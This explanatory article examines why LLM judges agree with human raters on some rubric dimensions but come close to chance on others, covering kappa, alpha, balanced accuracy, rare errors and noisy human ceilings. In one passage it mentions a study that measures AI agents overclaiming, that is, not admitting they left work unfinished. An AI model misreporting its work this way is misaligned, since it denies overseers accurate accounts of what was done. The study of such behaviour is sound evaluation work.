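# Why LLM judges are reliable on some rubric dimensions and near chance on others

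## How an LLM judge scores a text, and what "near chance" means

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score or compare texts, usually the output of another language model. Developers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which mostly count the words a text shares with a reference answer, miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good. The practice has spread quickly. In the medical literature alone, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026 for their review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*.

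Most LLM judges score a text against a rubric, and their scores are more reliable on some dimensions than on others. The same judge can agree closely with people on how clear an answer is but do little better than chance on whether its facts are right.

### What goes in and what comes out

A rubric is a list of what to look for when scoring a text, with descriptions of better and worse performance. A rubric dimension is one named quality, such as clarity or factuality, that a rater scores separately. A rubric item is a single, narrower criterion, such as "states the maximum daily dose", that a rater usually marks as met or not met. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which yield a score for each criterion. A verdict can be a yes or no, a level on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5, or an unordered category.

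The input is a text prompt. A typical one, printed in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), contains an instruction, the answer to it and the wording of one criterion. It asks for written feedback and then a whole number from 0 to 4. Some set-ups add a source document or a reference answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the solution to grade. It scores each dimension, for a total of up to 100 points, and the total is converted to the 0-to-18 scale of German law schools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference answer particularly for factual tasks, where the judge may not have reliable knowledge.

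In pointwise judging, the judge scores one text at a time, while in pairwise judging it picks the better of two texts or declares a tie. Pairwise verdicts are enough for collecting preferences, but *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that grading, feedback and reward modelling need an absolute score. The same judge can also give different results in the two formats. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times in each format on 29 pairs of strong answers. The models often picked a winner even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale.

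### A clear answer with one wrong dose

In an invented example, an adult asks a chatbot how to treat a headache with paracetamol (acetaminophen). The answer opens with its recommendation, gives the steps in a sensible order, explains when to see a doctor and avoids jargon. But it gives the maximum dose for 24 hours as 6 grams, and the usual adult limit is 4 grams.

The rubric asks for two scores from 1 to 5. The answer deserves a score at or near 5 for content quality, which covers how clear, well organised and complete it is. It deserves a low score for factuality, which covers whether its claims are true, because following its one false claim could damage someone's liver. A judge that gives 5 for both is right about content quality and wrong about factuality. That could happen through a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities, or because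 the prompt didn't include the correct limit.

An average over the two dimensions would hide the mistake, and people act on these scores. Yagubyan lists model rankings, public leaderboards and the training of reward models among the uses of judges, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, add decisions about whether to release a model. Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric scores from a Gemini model directly as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on the prompts they also used to pick the best version. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some content and factual criteria remained unresolved. If a judge gives full marks for factuality to every clear answer, training on those marks will improve clarity without correcting the dose.

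### Measuring agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers compare its scores with a human reference, which is a set of ratings people gave the same texts. Studies build this reference in different ways, so agreement with humans always means agreement with one study's version of it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) averaged the scores of nine annotators. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) used one annotator's labels for 900 answers and had a second annotator label 300 of them as a check. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error as present only if both of its two annotators flagged it, so a judge gets no credit for catching an error that one of them missed.

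**Raw agreement** is the share of texts on which the judge and the human reference give the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{number of matching verdicts}}{\text{number of texts}}$$

The rate of agreement expected by chance depends on the labels. Random guessing matches half the time with two equally common verdicts and a third of the time with three. If one verdict dominates, two raters who both favour it will often agree without distinguishing between texts at all.

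**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

where $p_{1k}$ is the share of texts to which the first rater gives verdict $k$, $p_{2k}$ is the same share for the second rater, and $p_e$ is therefore the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that a judge checks 100 health answers for wrong doses:

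| | Human reference: faulty | Human reference: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: faulty | 30 | 20 |
| Judge: sound | 20 | 30 |

The judge and the reference match on 60 of the 100 answers, so $p_o = 0.60$. Each calls half the answers faulty, so $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. Kappa is $(0.60 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.20$. Suppose the same judge also marks the same answers as well or badly written, again with an even split, and matches people on 90 of them. Kappa is then $0.40/0.50 = 0.80$. On a widely used verbal scale that Han and colleagues reproduce, 0.20 counts as "slight" agreement and 0.80 as "substantial". With only 100 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.20 runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.39.

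For ordered scores, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 5 against a 1 counts sixteen times as much as a 5 against a 4. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that kappa can drop when nearly all labels are the same, even if the raters agree on most texts.

**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement instead:

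$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between raters, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to the texts at random. Alpha is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the table above it is 0.204, almost the same as kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) explain in *Reliability without Validity* that alpha has the advantage of handling more than two raters and working on ordered and numerical scales.

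**Correlation** measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson's version, for judge scores $x_i$ and human scores $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Unrelated scores give an $r$ of about 0, and a perfect straight-line relation gives 1. Spearman's $\rho$ is the same calculation on ranks. Neither measures how lenient the judge is. A judge that marks every text exactly one point below the human score has a correlation of 1 and a raw agreement of zero. This offset doesn't matter for ranking texts, but it matters a great deal if there is a pass mark.

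**Balanced accuracy** applies to verdicts with two values. It averages the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it passes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faulty items flagged}}{\text{all faulty items}} + \frac{\text{sound items passed}}{\text{all sound items}}\right)$$

Chance is 0.5, the score of a coin toss. A judge that passes everything also scores 0.5, because it gets every sound item right and every faulty item wrong. The judge in the table scores 0.60.

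Collot and colleagues prefer this measure for choosing a judge that will compare models, and they show algebraically that a weak judge understates the difference between models. Let $J$ be twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. If two models' true error rates differ by $\Delta x$, the rates at which the judge flags errors will differ by only $J \cdot \Delta x$ on average. For the judge in the table, $J$ is 0.2. If one chatbot gives wrong doses in 10 percentage points more of its answers than another, the judge's flag rates will differ by about 2 points, a gap that sampling noise can easily hide on a few hundred questions.

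"Near chance" means a kappa, alpha or correlation close to 0, or a balanced accuracy close to 0.5. Whether such a number counts against the judge also depends on how well people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) follows the usual practice of comparing each judge-human kappa with human-human agreement, the same statistic computed between independent human raters. If two doctors reached a kappa of only 0.25 with each other on some dimension, a judge at 0.20 would be doing about as well as could be expected, but the same judge would be failing if the doctors had reached 0.80.

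### Three things "reliable" can mean

Some papers call a judge reliable because it gives the same verdict when asked again about the same input. This repeatability is imperfect even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts with the same answer pairs and instructions. The win, tie or loss outcome changed on 21.2 percent of prompts, though the total score moved by only about one point. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 80 percent of 50 comparisons. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model, gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 91.1 percent of 774 items. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because Claude had a different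 task, which was to decide whether an AI agent had admitted to leaving work unfinished.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Tiwari had Llama-3-8B score 300 answers three times each. It gave identical scores on 97.3 percent of them, but its correlation with the human average was 0.275. Llama-3-8B is a small, old model, and it was grading the output of an even smaller one, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the gap. Norman and colleagues show how position bias can produce such a gap. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, regardless of the answers' quality. In their tests, Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it strongly preferred answers in one position, and its kappa with human experts on the same benchmark was 0.406.

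LLM judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to rate how comprehensive some legal analyses were. The three judges had an alpha of 0.41 with one another, but their correlations with the average rating of three law students were only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges share a rating pattern of their own. That is plausible, but the study covered just 22 cases, and most of the human ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation for the judges' ratings to correlate with.

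At least two of the three properties, agreement among judges and agreement with people, can also be high together. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, pairs of LLM judgments matched on 94.1 percent of met-or-not-met verdicts. A single judgment matched a human reviewer on 89.9 percent (kappa 0.74), and the two human reviewers matched each other on 89.6 percent (kappa 0.75). Repeatability and agreement among judges therefore cannot replace measuring the gap between judges and people on each dimension.

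### Factuality and groundedness

Factuality is easy to confuse with groundedness, which is whether a given source supports the text, even if the source is false. Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for failures of both. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term widened from content that the input does not support to content that is false about the world. This shift matters in healthcare, where there is often no single authoritative document to check against.

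Valjakka and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which corresponds to groundedness, from factual correctness. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim, such as a number or a name, is untrue. An answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. Treating every contradiction of the reference as an error works only if the reference is correct. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, where the answer "Paris" is true but contradicts the document.

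If the judge of the headache answer is given a patient leaflet, the same combinations appear. If the leaflet gives the limit as 4 grams, the answer's 6 grams is both ungrounded and false. If the leaflet misprints the limit as 6 grams, the answer is grounded but still false and dangerous. If the answer correctly mentions that Americans call the drug acetaminophen and the leaflet does not, that remark is true but ungrounded. A groundedness check needs only the two texts, while a factuality check needs the correct limit, which can come from a trustworthy source in the prompt, a search, or the judge's training.

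## How much judge-human agreement varies from one dimension to the next

### One judge across twenty datasets

The broadest comparison is *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which had 11 language models rate texts that people had already rated, drawn from 20 datasets. The collection, JUDGE-BENCH, has over 70,000 items and covers properties from grammaticality to toxicity. Where the human raters' original instructions were available, the models received the same ones and were also told to answer without explaining. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categorical judgments and Spearman's correlation for graded scores.

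GPT-4o, one of the strongest judges in the group, had an average kappa of 0.28, but few of its individual results were close to that. Its kappa was 0.84 for deciding which of two outputs followed an instruction and 0.72 for deciding whether a one-sentence summary was consistent with a news article. On medical safety, which involved grading how serious a health question was and how risky the answer was, its kappa was 0.01. On the safety of chatbot replies in the DICES-990 dataset, it was −0.24, meaning GPT-4o agreed with people less often than would be expected by chance.

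Some of these failures stem from how the models answered. In the DICES data, the models could answer "unsure", and they tended to choose that or "unsafe" rather than "safe". On the medical questions, many models offered advice or an explanation instead of picking a label, and GPT-4o gave a usable label only 35 percent of the time. The researchers replaced each unusable answer with a random label, which pulls kappa towards 0. But this doesn't fully explain the low agreement, because Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B gave usable labels at least 96 percent of the time and still had kappas of −0.03 and −0.02.

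Human disagreement explains part of the spread. For each dataset that had several raters, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a ceiling by measuring how well a single rater agrees with the group's combined rating. The ceiling for the news summaries was 0.74, so GPT-4o, at 0.72, matched the group about as well as a single rater would. The ceiling for DICES-990 was only 0.27. But in a dataset on whether a chain of logical reasoning is valid, GPT-4o reached only 0.42 even though the raters agreed completely, giving a ceiling of 1.0.

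Sorting the graded results by property gives no clear ranking either. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best at judging verbosity and whether a reply plausibly belongs to a conversation, while two Mixtral models did best at judging coherence and consistency with a source. The only consistent result was that every model did badly at judging how engaging a reply is.

Agreement can vary widely even when the judge is rating the same property. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of English-to-German translations was 0.63 on a 2020 dataset and 0.22 on one from 2023, where different raters used a different scale. On instruction following, Mixtral-8x7B's kappa was 0.54 when the wrong answers were ordinary and 0.06 when researchers had written them to fool a judge. On graded ratings of step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation ranged from 0.82 for school mathematics problems to 0.49 for a set of questions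 about whether one sentence follows from another.

All the models agreed better with non-expert raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts, and perhaps the models, rely more on surface features. But experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the texts could account for the difference.

Every judge in JUDGE-BENCH is at least two years old, so the benchmark's agreement levels are out of date. More recent studies also find that agreement varies from one dimension to the next.

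### Five criteria for the same research plans

The texts, raters and question all change from one JUDGE-BENCH dataset to the next, so a cleaner comparison holds the texts and raters fixed. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and compared its plans with the original model's. For each of 100 machine learning research goals, three experts read one plan from each model and chose the better one on each of five criteria, with 45 minutes per comparison. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet judged the same pairs on the same criteria, and the researchers compared each model's choices with the experts' majority vote.

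The judges matched the experts 78 to 84 percent of the time on which plan better addresses the goal's requirements, but only 50 to 66 percent of the time on which plan is clearer to execute. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that judges do better on objective criteria than on subjective ones.

Kappa doesn't support that reading. GPT-5-Thinking's kappa was nearly the same on requirements (0.326) and clear execution (0.325). Claude's was −0.085 on requirements and 0.220 on clear execution, which reverses the order. The raw percentages mislead because the experts preferred the trained model's plan on requirements 77.1 percent of the time, so a judge could agree with them about that often by always choosing that plan. The same strategy would have failed on clear execution, where the experts preferred the trained model's plan 43.7 percent of the time.

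Measured by kappa, no criterion was hard for all three judges. Predicted outcomes, meaning which plan would lead to better research results, was GPT-5-Thinking's best criterion (0.407) and Gemini's worst (0.012). Requirements was Gemini's best (0.257) and Claude's worst. A developer who tested only one of these judges would get the wrong idea of which criteria LLM judges can handle.

The experts and the judges also marked individual rubric items as met or not met. The judges agreed with 89 to 98 percent of the experts' "not met" marks but only 22 to 49 percent of their "met" marks. Balanced accuracy was therefore 0.60 to 0.70, only slightly above chance. GPT-5-Thinking, the best judge of overall preference, was the worst at marking individual items.

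The judges and experts seem to have disagreed more because they applied different standards than because the judges couldn't understand the plans. The judges' grading procedure counted an item as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, including that it be detailed, well justified and cost-efficient. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

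### Factuality as a judge's worst dimension, and as its best

Two studies from 2026 give opposite impressions of how well judges handle facts. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, answered 43 questions, and three people scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for groundedness and for correctness. GPT-5.4 then scored the same answers using the rubric, three scored examples and the policy passages the chatbot had retrieved. The researchers had also written a correct answer to every question, but they don't list those answers among the judge's inputs.

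The judge's agreement with human raters, measured by linear-weighted kappa, was 0.400 on groundedness and 0.144 on correctness. This measure counts each disagreement in proportion to its size. Pairs of human raters also agreed less on correctness, averaging 0.60 compared with 0.87 on groundedness, but the judge's agreement dropped by a larger proportion. The judge also scored correctness too generously, averaging 1.44 against the raters' 1.24.

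The judge could check groundedness from the retrieved passages alone, but those passages were not always enough to determine whether an answer was correct. Measured separately, the retriever missed the relevant text for 4 of the 36 questions that the policies could answer.

The researchers then ran the same Llama model at full numerical precision through a hosted service, instead of the compressed version the chatbot had used. The answers improved, and the three people scored the new ones. With the same judge and rubric, kappa on groundedness barely changed, at 0.389, while kappa on correctness rose to 0.463. The judge had previously agreed with people less on correctness than on groundedness, but now it agreed with them more. Missing passages can't explain this reversal.

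Farinas and colleagues suggest that agreement on correctness rises with the quality of the answers, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two sets of answers, and the two runs also differed in provider and in the code that retrieved the passages. The results better support a practical warning about relying on the judge. Human raters scored the full-precision model clearly higher on correctness than the compressed one (1.43 against 1.24), but the judge's scores showed a much smaller gain. A university that relied on the judge would have underestimated how much correctness it lost by compressing the model.

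Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, report far better judge-human agreement on a dimension they call factuality. Model editing means changing a single fact stored in a language model without retraining it. In one example, the edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The researchers then ask the edited model which famous food people associate with the city he comes from. The right answer is now cheesesteaks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored such answers from 0 to 5, and human raters scored 100 of them with the same rubric. The correlation between the model's scores and the human scores was 0.884 for factuality and 0.861 for fluency.

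So the judge was, if anything, better on factuality. But the rubric measures whether the reasoning in the answer uses the new fact, and an answer that relies on the real-world fact scores 0. The judge only has to compare the answer with a short statement. This is an unusually simple groundedness check, and it doesn't require knowledge of where Spike Hughes came from.

The scores also bunch at the two ends of the scale. Ye and colleagues give the distribution for only one case, in which 57 percent of answers scored 5 and 24 percent scored 0. A judge that can tell clear successes from clear failures will get a high correlation on such data, even if it grades the answers in between poorly.

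Judges can also do well on less artificial facts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on whether GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes were correct. They agreed on 88.3 percent of answers, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.74 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. The human raters, who had the official answer and the relevant legal documents, reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other. Unlike the JAMN Bot judge, which was too generous, this judge made nearly all its errors by being too strict. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

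A judge can also do poorly when it has the right source. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) scored chatbot answers about UK public health guidance. Two experts rated 100 answers on four criteria. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, received the one relevant passage of guidance, a reference answer and detailed instructions for each criterion. It agreed most with the experts on completeness and faithfulness (whether the answer adds anything that isn't in the guidance). It was less reliable on clarity and factual consistency (whether the parts of the answer that draw on the guidance are accurate). The judge had everything it needed in the prompt, so a lack of evidence can't explain the weaker results.

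A dimension's name is therefore not enough to determine how hard it is to judge. Judging "factuality" can mean comparing an answer with one sentence, checking it against a passage that may or may not contain the relevant rule, or recalling the truth from memory. Clarity is not always easy to judge either. To predict how well a judge will do, one has to know what it compared the text with, which texts it graded and what the human raters counted as a pass.

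Other studies from 2026 find the weak spot in yet other places, or find none:

- In *Ask or Answer* (2026), on replies to health misinformation, agreement was strongest on overall quality and on whether the advice was practical and tailored to the person. It was weakest on "personalized grounding", which was also where the three human raters agreed least.
- *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests whether models ask for clarification when a scientific task is ambiguous or contradictory. Its two judges had correlations of at least 0.90 with people on the measures of clarification, but kappas of only 0.47 on one of the two headline outcomes.
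- In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the average correlation between judges and people was 0.418 for task quality but 0.207 and 0.239 for two more subjective rubrics.
- In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judges' kappas with the combined labels of five experts were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three dimensions, all within the range of the experts' agreement with one another.

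### The measurements side by side

The table below gives the main results. Kappa (κ), Spearman's correlation (ρ) and Pearson's correlation (r) are different scales, so rows are best compared within the same study. The JUDGE-BENCH rows are for GPT-4o. Their human figures, marked with an asterisk, compare one rater with the combined rating, which usually gives higher agreement than comparing two individual raters.

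| Study | Dimension | Human-human agreement | Judge-human agreement | Material shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaresco and colleagues | Consistency of a summary with its source | κ 0.74* | κ 0.72 | Summary and news article |
| Bavaresco and colleagues | Safety of a chatbot reply (DICES-990) | κ 0.27* | κ −0.24 | Reply and earlier conversation |
| Bavaresco and colleagues | Quality of a recipe, six properties | ρ 0.65* | ρ 0.78 | Recipe |
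| Goel and colleagues | Addresses requirements | not reported | κ −0.09 to 0.33 | Research goal and two plans |
| Goel and colleagues | Clear to execute | not reported | κ 0.09 to 0.33 | Research goal and two plans |
| Goel and colleagues | Rubric items met | not reported | κ 0.10 to 0.25 | Goal, plan, rubric and general guidelines |
| Farinas and colleagues, compressed model | Groundedness | κ 0.87 | κ 0.40 | Retrieved policy passages, rubric, three scored examples |
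| Farinas and colleagues, compressed model | Correctness | κ 0.60 | κ 0.14 | The same |
| Farinas and colleagues, full-precision model | Groundedness | α 0.66 | κ 0.39 | The same |
| Farinas and colleagues, full-precision model | Correctness | α 0.64 | κ 0.46 | The same |
| Ye and colleagues | Factuality (use of the edited fact) | not reported | r 0.88 | Answer, edited fact and rubric |
| Ye and colleagues | Fluency | not reported | r 0.86 | Answer and rubric |

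Many of these numbers are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Several come from small appendix checks that researchers ran to justify using a judge for another purpose. Even with 100 pairs of plans, Goel and colleagues report wide margins of error for overall preference: 0.441 ± 0.196 for GPT-5-Thinking, 0.269 ± 0.226 for Gemini and 0.076 ± 0.163 for Claude. GPT-5-Thinking is clearly better than chance and Claude may not be, but the margins are too wide to tell whether GPT-5-Thinking is better than Gemini. The kappas for single criteria are reported without margins but are probably about as uncertain, so the differences between the judges' best and worst criteria are only rough estimates.

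By a rough calculation, each JAMN Bot kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. The gap between 0.400 and 0.144 could therefore be noise, and the rise in the correctness kappa from 0.144 to 0.463 is close to the limit of what noise could produce. The correlations in the model-editing study are more precise, with ranges of roughly 0.83 to 0.92 for factuality and 0.80 to 0.90 for fluency. Both are clearly high, but the ranges overlap so much that the order of the two dimensions means little. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several judges with a legal expert on 30 documents. Many of the kappas fell in the range usually called "fair", but after computing confidence intervals the researchers concluded that the scores were not reliable.

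Published agreement figures may also be higher than is typical, because a team that finds its judge failing on a dimension can rewrite the prompt, change the judge or stop relying on that score before it publishes. *SCICONVBENCH* openly does something similar by keeping the two measures with the weakest agreement only as secondary diagnostics.

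## When the statistic makes a dimension look worse than it is

Rating more texts reduces sampling error, but agreement statistics also depend on how often texts fail, how noisy the human scores are, how much the texts differ in quality, and which scale the raters use. A larger sample doesn't remove these effects. They vary between dimensions, so a judge can look much worse on factuality than on clarity even if it judges both equally well.

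### Rare errors and low kappa

Suppose a judge checks 100 health answers for clear writing and then for wrong doses, and matches the human reference on 90 of them each time. Fifty of the answers are clearly written, but only five contain a wrong dose.

| | Clear writing | Correct dose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human both pass | 45 | 90 |
| Judge and human both fail | 45 | 0 |
| Only the judge fails | 5 | 5 |
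| Only the human fails | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.47 |

On doses, the judge and the human each pass 95 of 100 answers and never fail the same one, so they agree on 90. Two raters who each passed 95 percent of answers at random would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ of them. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about −0.05.

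The first column closely resembles a real result. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a phone, compared GPT-5.4 Mini's pass-or-fail verdicts with human ones on 128 runs. Raw agreement was 89 percent and kappa was 0.77, which implies that passes and fails were about equally common.

In the second column, the judge missed every wrong dose, so its low kappa partly reflects a real failure. But five wrong doses are too few to tell how bad the judge is. A judge that catches 30 percent of wrong doses would miss all five about one time in six.

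Kappa can also be low for a judge that catches most errors. A judge that flags 80 percent of faulty answers and passes 90 percent of sound ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 however common errors are, but its kappa is 0.70 if half the answers are faulty, 0.39 if 5 percent are, and 0.12 if 1 percent are. When errors are rare, even a small rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones. This is particularly likely to lower kappa for factuality when a strong model wrote the answers, because most of them will contain no serious error.

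The same problem occurs with human raters. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people label whether customer-service agents had followed company policy. After the two met to align their criteria, their raw agreement rose from 65.0 to 74.2 percent, but kappa was still only 0.306. Both had started marking more agents compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

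Some researchers respond by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because the study's validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. The two alternatives make different assumptions about chance, so they don't drop sharply when one label dominates. But they can hide a failure. The dose judge found none of the wrong doses, yet AC1 gives it 0.89. PABAK, which is $2p_o - 1$ for two labels, gives it 0.80, the same as for clear writing.

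Using balanced accuracy can change which judge a developer should choose. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, 8.3 percent of them faulty. Judge A catches 76 percent of the faulty items and Judge B catches 57 percent, but B raises fewer false alarms. B scores higher on raw accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and on kappa (about 0.42 against 0.38, calculated from the published counts), while A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

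A is the better choice for comparing error rates between models. It might be the worse choice if a person has to review every flag, because only about a third of its flags are correct. Studies of factuality should therefore report how many items are faulty and what share of those the judge flags, along with balanced accuracy.

### Noisy human scores set a ceiling

A judge can also look bad because the human scores are unreliable. Suppose rater $i$ gives a text the score $x_i = t + e_i$, where $t$ is the text's true quality and $e_i$ is the rater's own error. If the errors are independent of $t$ and of each other, and equally large for every rater, then two raters correlate at

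$$R = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of true quality and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. A perfect judge would give every text the score $t$. Its correlation with one rater would be

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{R}$$

If two raters' scores correlate at 0.36, a perfect judge's scores can correlate at only 0.60 with either rater's. That is still higher than 0.36, because only the rater's scores contain errors in this comparison.

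Averaging several raters cancels some of their errors. The reliability of an average of $k$ raters follows the Spearman–Brown formula,

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

and the ceiling rises to $\sqrt{R_k}$. One more human rater, who has errors of their own, would correlate with the average at $\sqrt{R \cdot R_k}$. With $R = 0.36$, the figures are:

| Raters in the average | Perfect judge | One more human rater |
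|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A judge that correlates at 0.55 with the average of ten people is therefore about as good as one person. A paper that compared this 0.55 with the 0.36 correlation between two individual raters would make the judge look much better than one person.

In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026), about 80 trained raters scored the fluency of 140 recordings of spoken English, nearly all by learners. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.393 on average, but a single rater correlated with the group average at 0.621. A fair comparison measures both the judge and individual people against the same kind of group average. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) does this for a GPT-5 judge, which correlated with the group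 average more closely than 29 of 36 participants did, and about as closely as the average of two randomly chosen participants.

This also explains how GPT-4o could exceed the human figure for recipes in Bavaresco and colleagues' study. That figure describes one rater, whose errors lower it, so a judge with smaller errors can score higher.

Ceilings vary by dimension, so correcting for them can change which dimension looks weakest. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-32B score 1,600 news summaries that three experts had already rated. Consistency here means factual consistency with the article.

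| Dimension | Judge against the experts' average | One expert against the other two | Ceiling for a perfect judge | Judge's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 64% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 46% |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 70% |

The judge's raw correlations on consistency and relevance are almost equal, so its weakness on consistency, the factual dimension, isn't visible in them. It did about as well as an individual expert on relevance but far worse than one on consistency. The human figures may be somewhat too high, because the experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones, so their errors were not independent.

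A low ceiling doesn't explain every low score either. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a model that estimates how safe streets look. The ceiling on the model's score was 0.366 with one human rating per image and would rise to 0.780 with ten. With the number of ratings the researchers had, the ceiling was 0.737, but the model reached 0.262, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its low score.

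Estimated ceilings can be very uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges across occupations, puts the ceiling for its occupation averages at about 0.30. That figure comes from a correlation of 0.049 between two random halves of the human raters. The interval around that correlation, 0.010 to 0.087, corresponds to ceilings from roughly 0.14 to 0.40.

The formula also treats whatever the raters have in common as the truth. If every rater believes the same outdated dose is correct, they will agree closely and the ceiling will be high, but a judge that scores by the current dose will do badly. Narayanan found that two human panels can each be reliable and still disagree with each other. Five crowdworkers had rated the same summaries as the experts, and their averages were consistent enough for a ceiling of about 0.91. The judge correlated with those averages at only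 0.03 to 0.07, and the experts' own average correlated with them at only 0.01 to 0.07. Correcting for noise would leave the judge's correlations close to zero, which would suggest that it had failed even though it did no worse than the experts.

### Similar texts and different scales

Correlation also falls when the texts are similar in quality, because $\sigma_t^2$ in the formula for $R$ shrinks while $\sigma_e^2$ stays the same. Suppose a judge and a human each have errors with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, their scores correlate at 0.80. If almost every text deserves a 4 or 5, and the standard deviation of true quality is 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.26. In both cases, the judge's and human's scores differ by a little over half a point on average.

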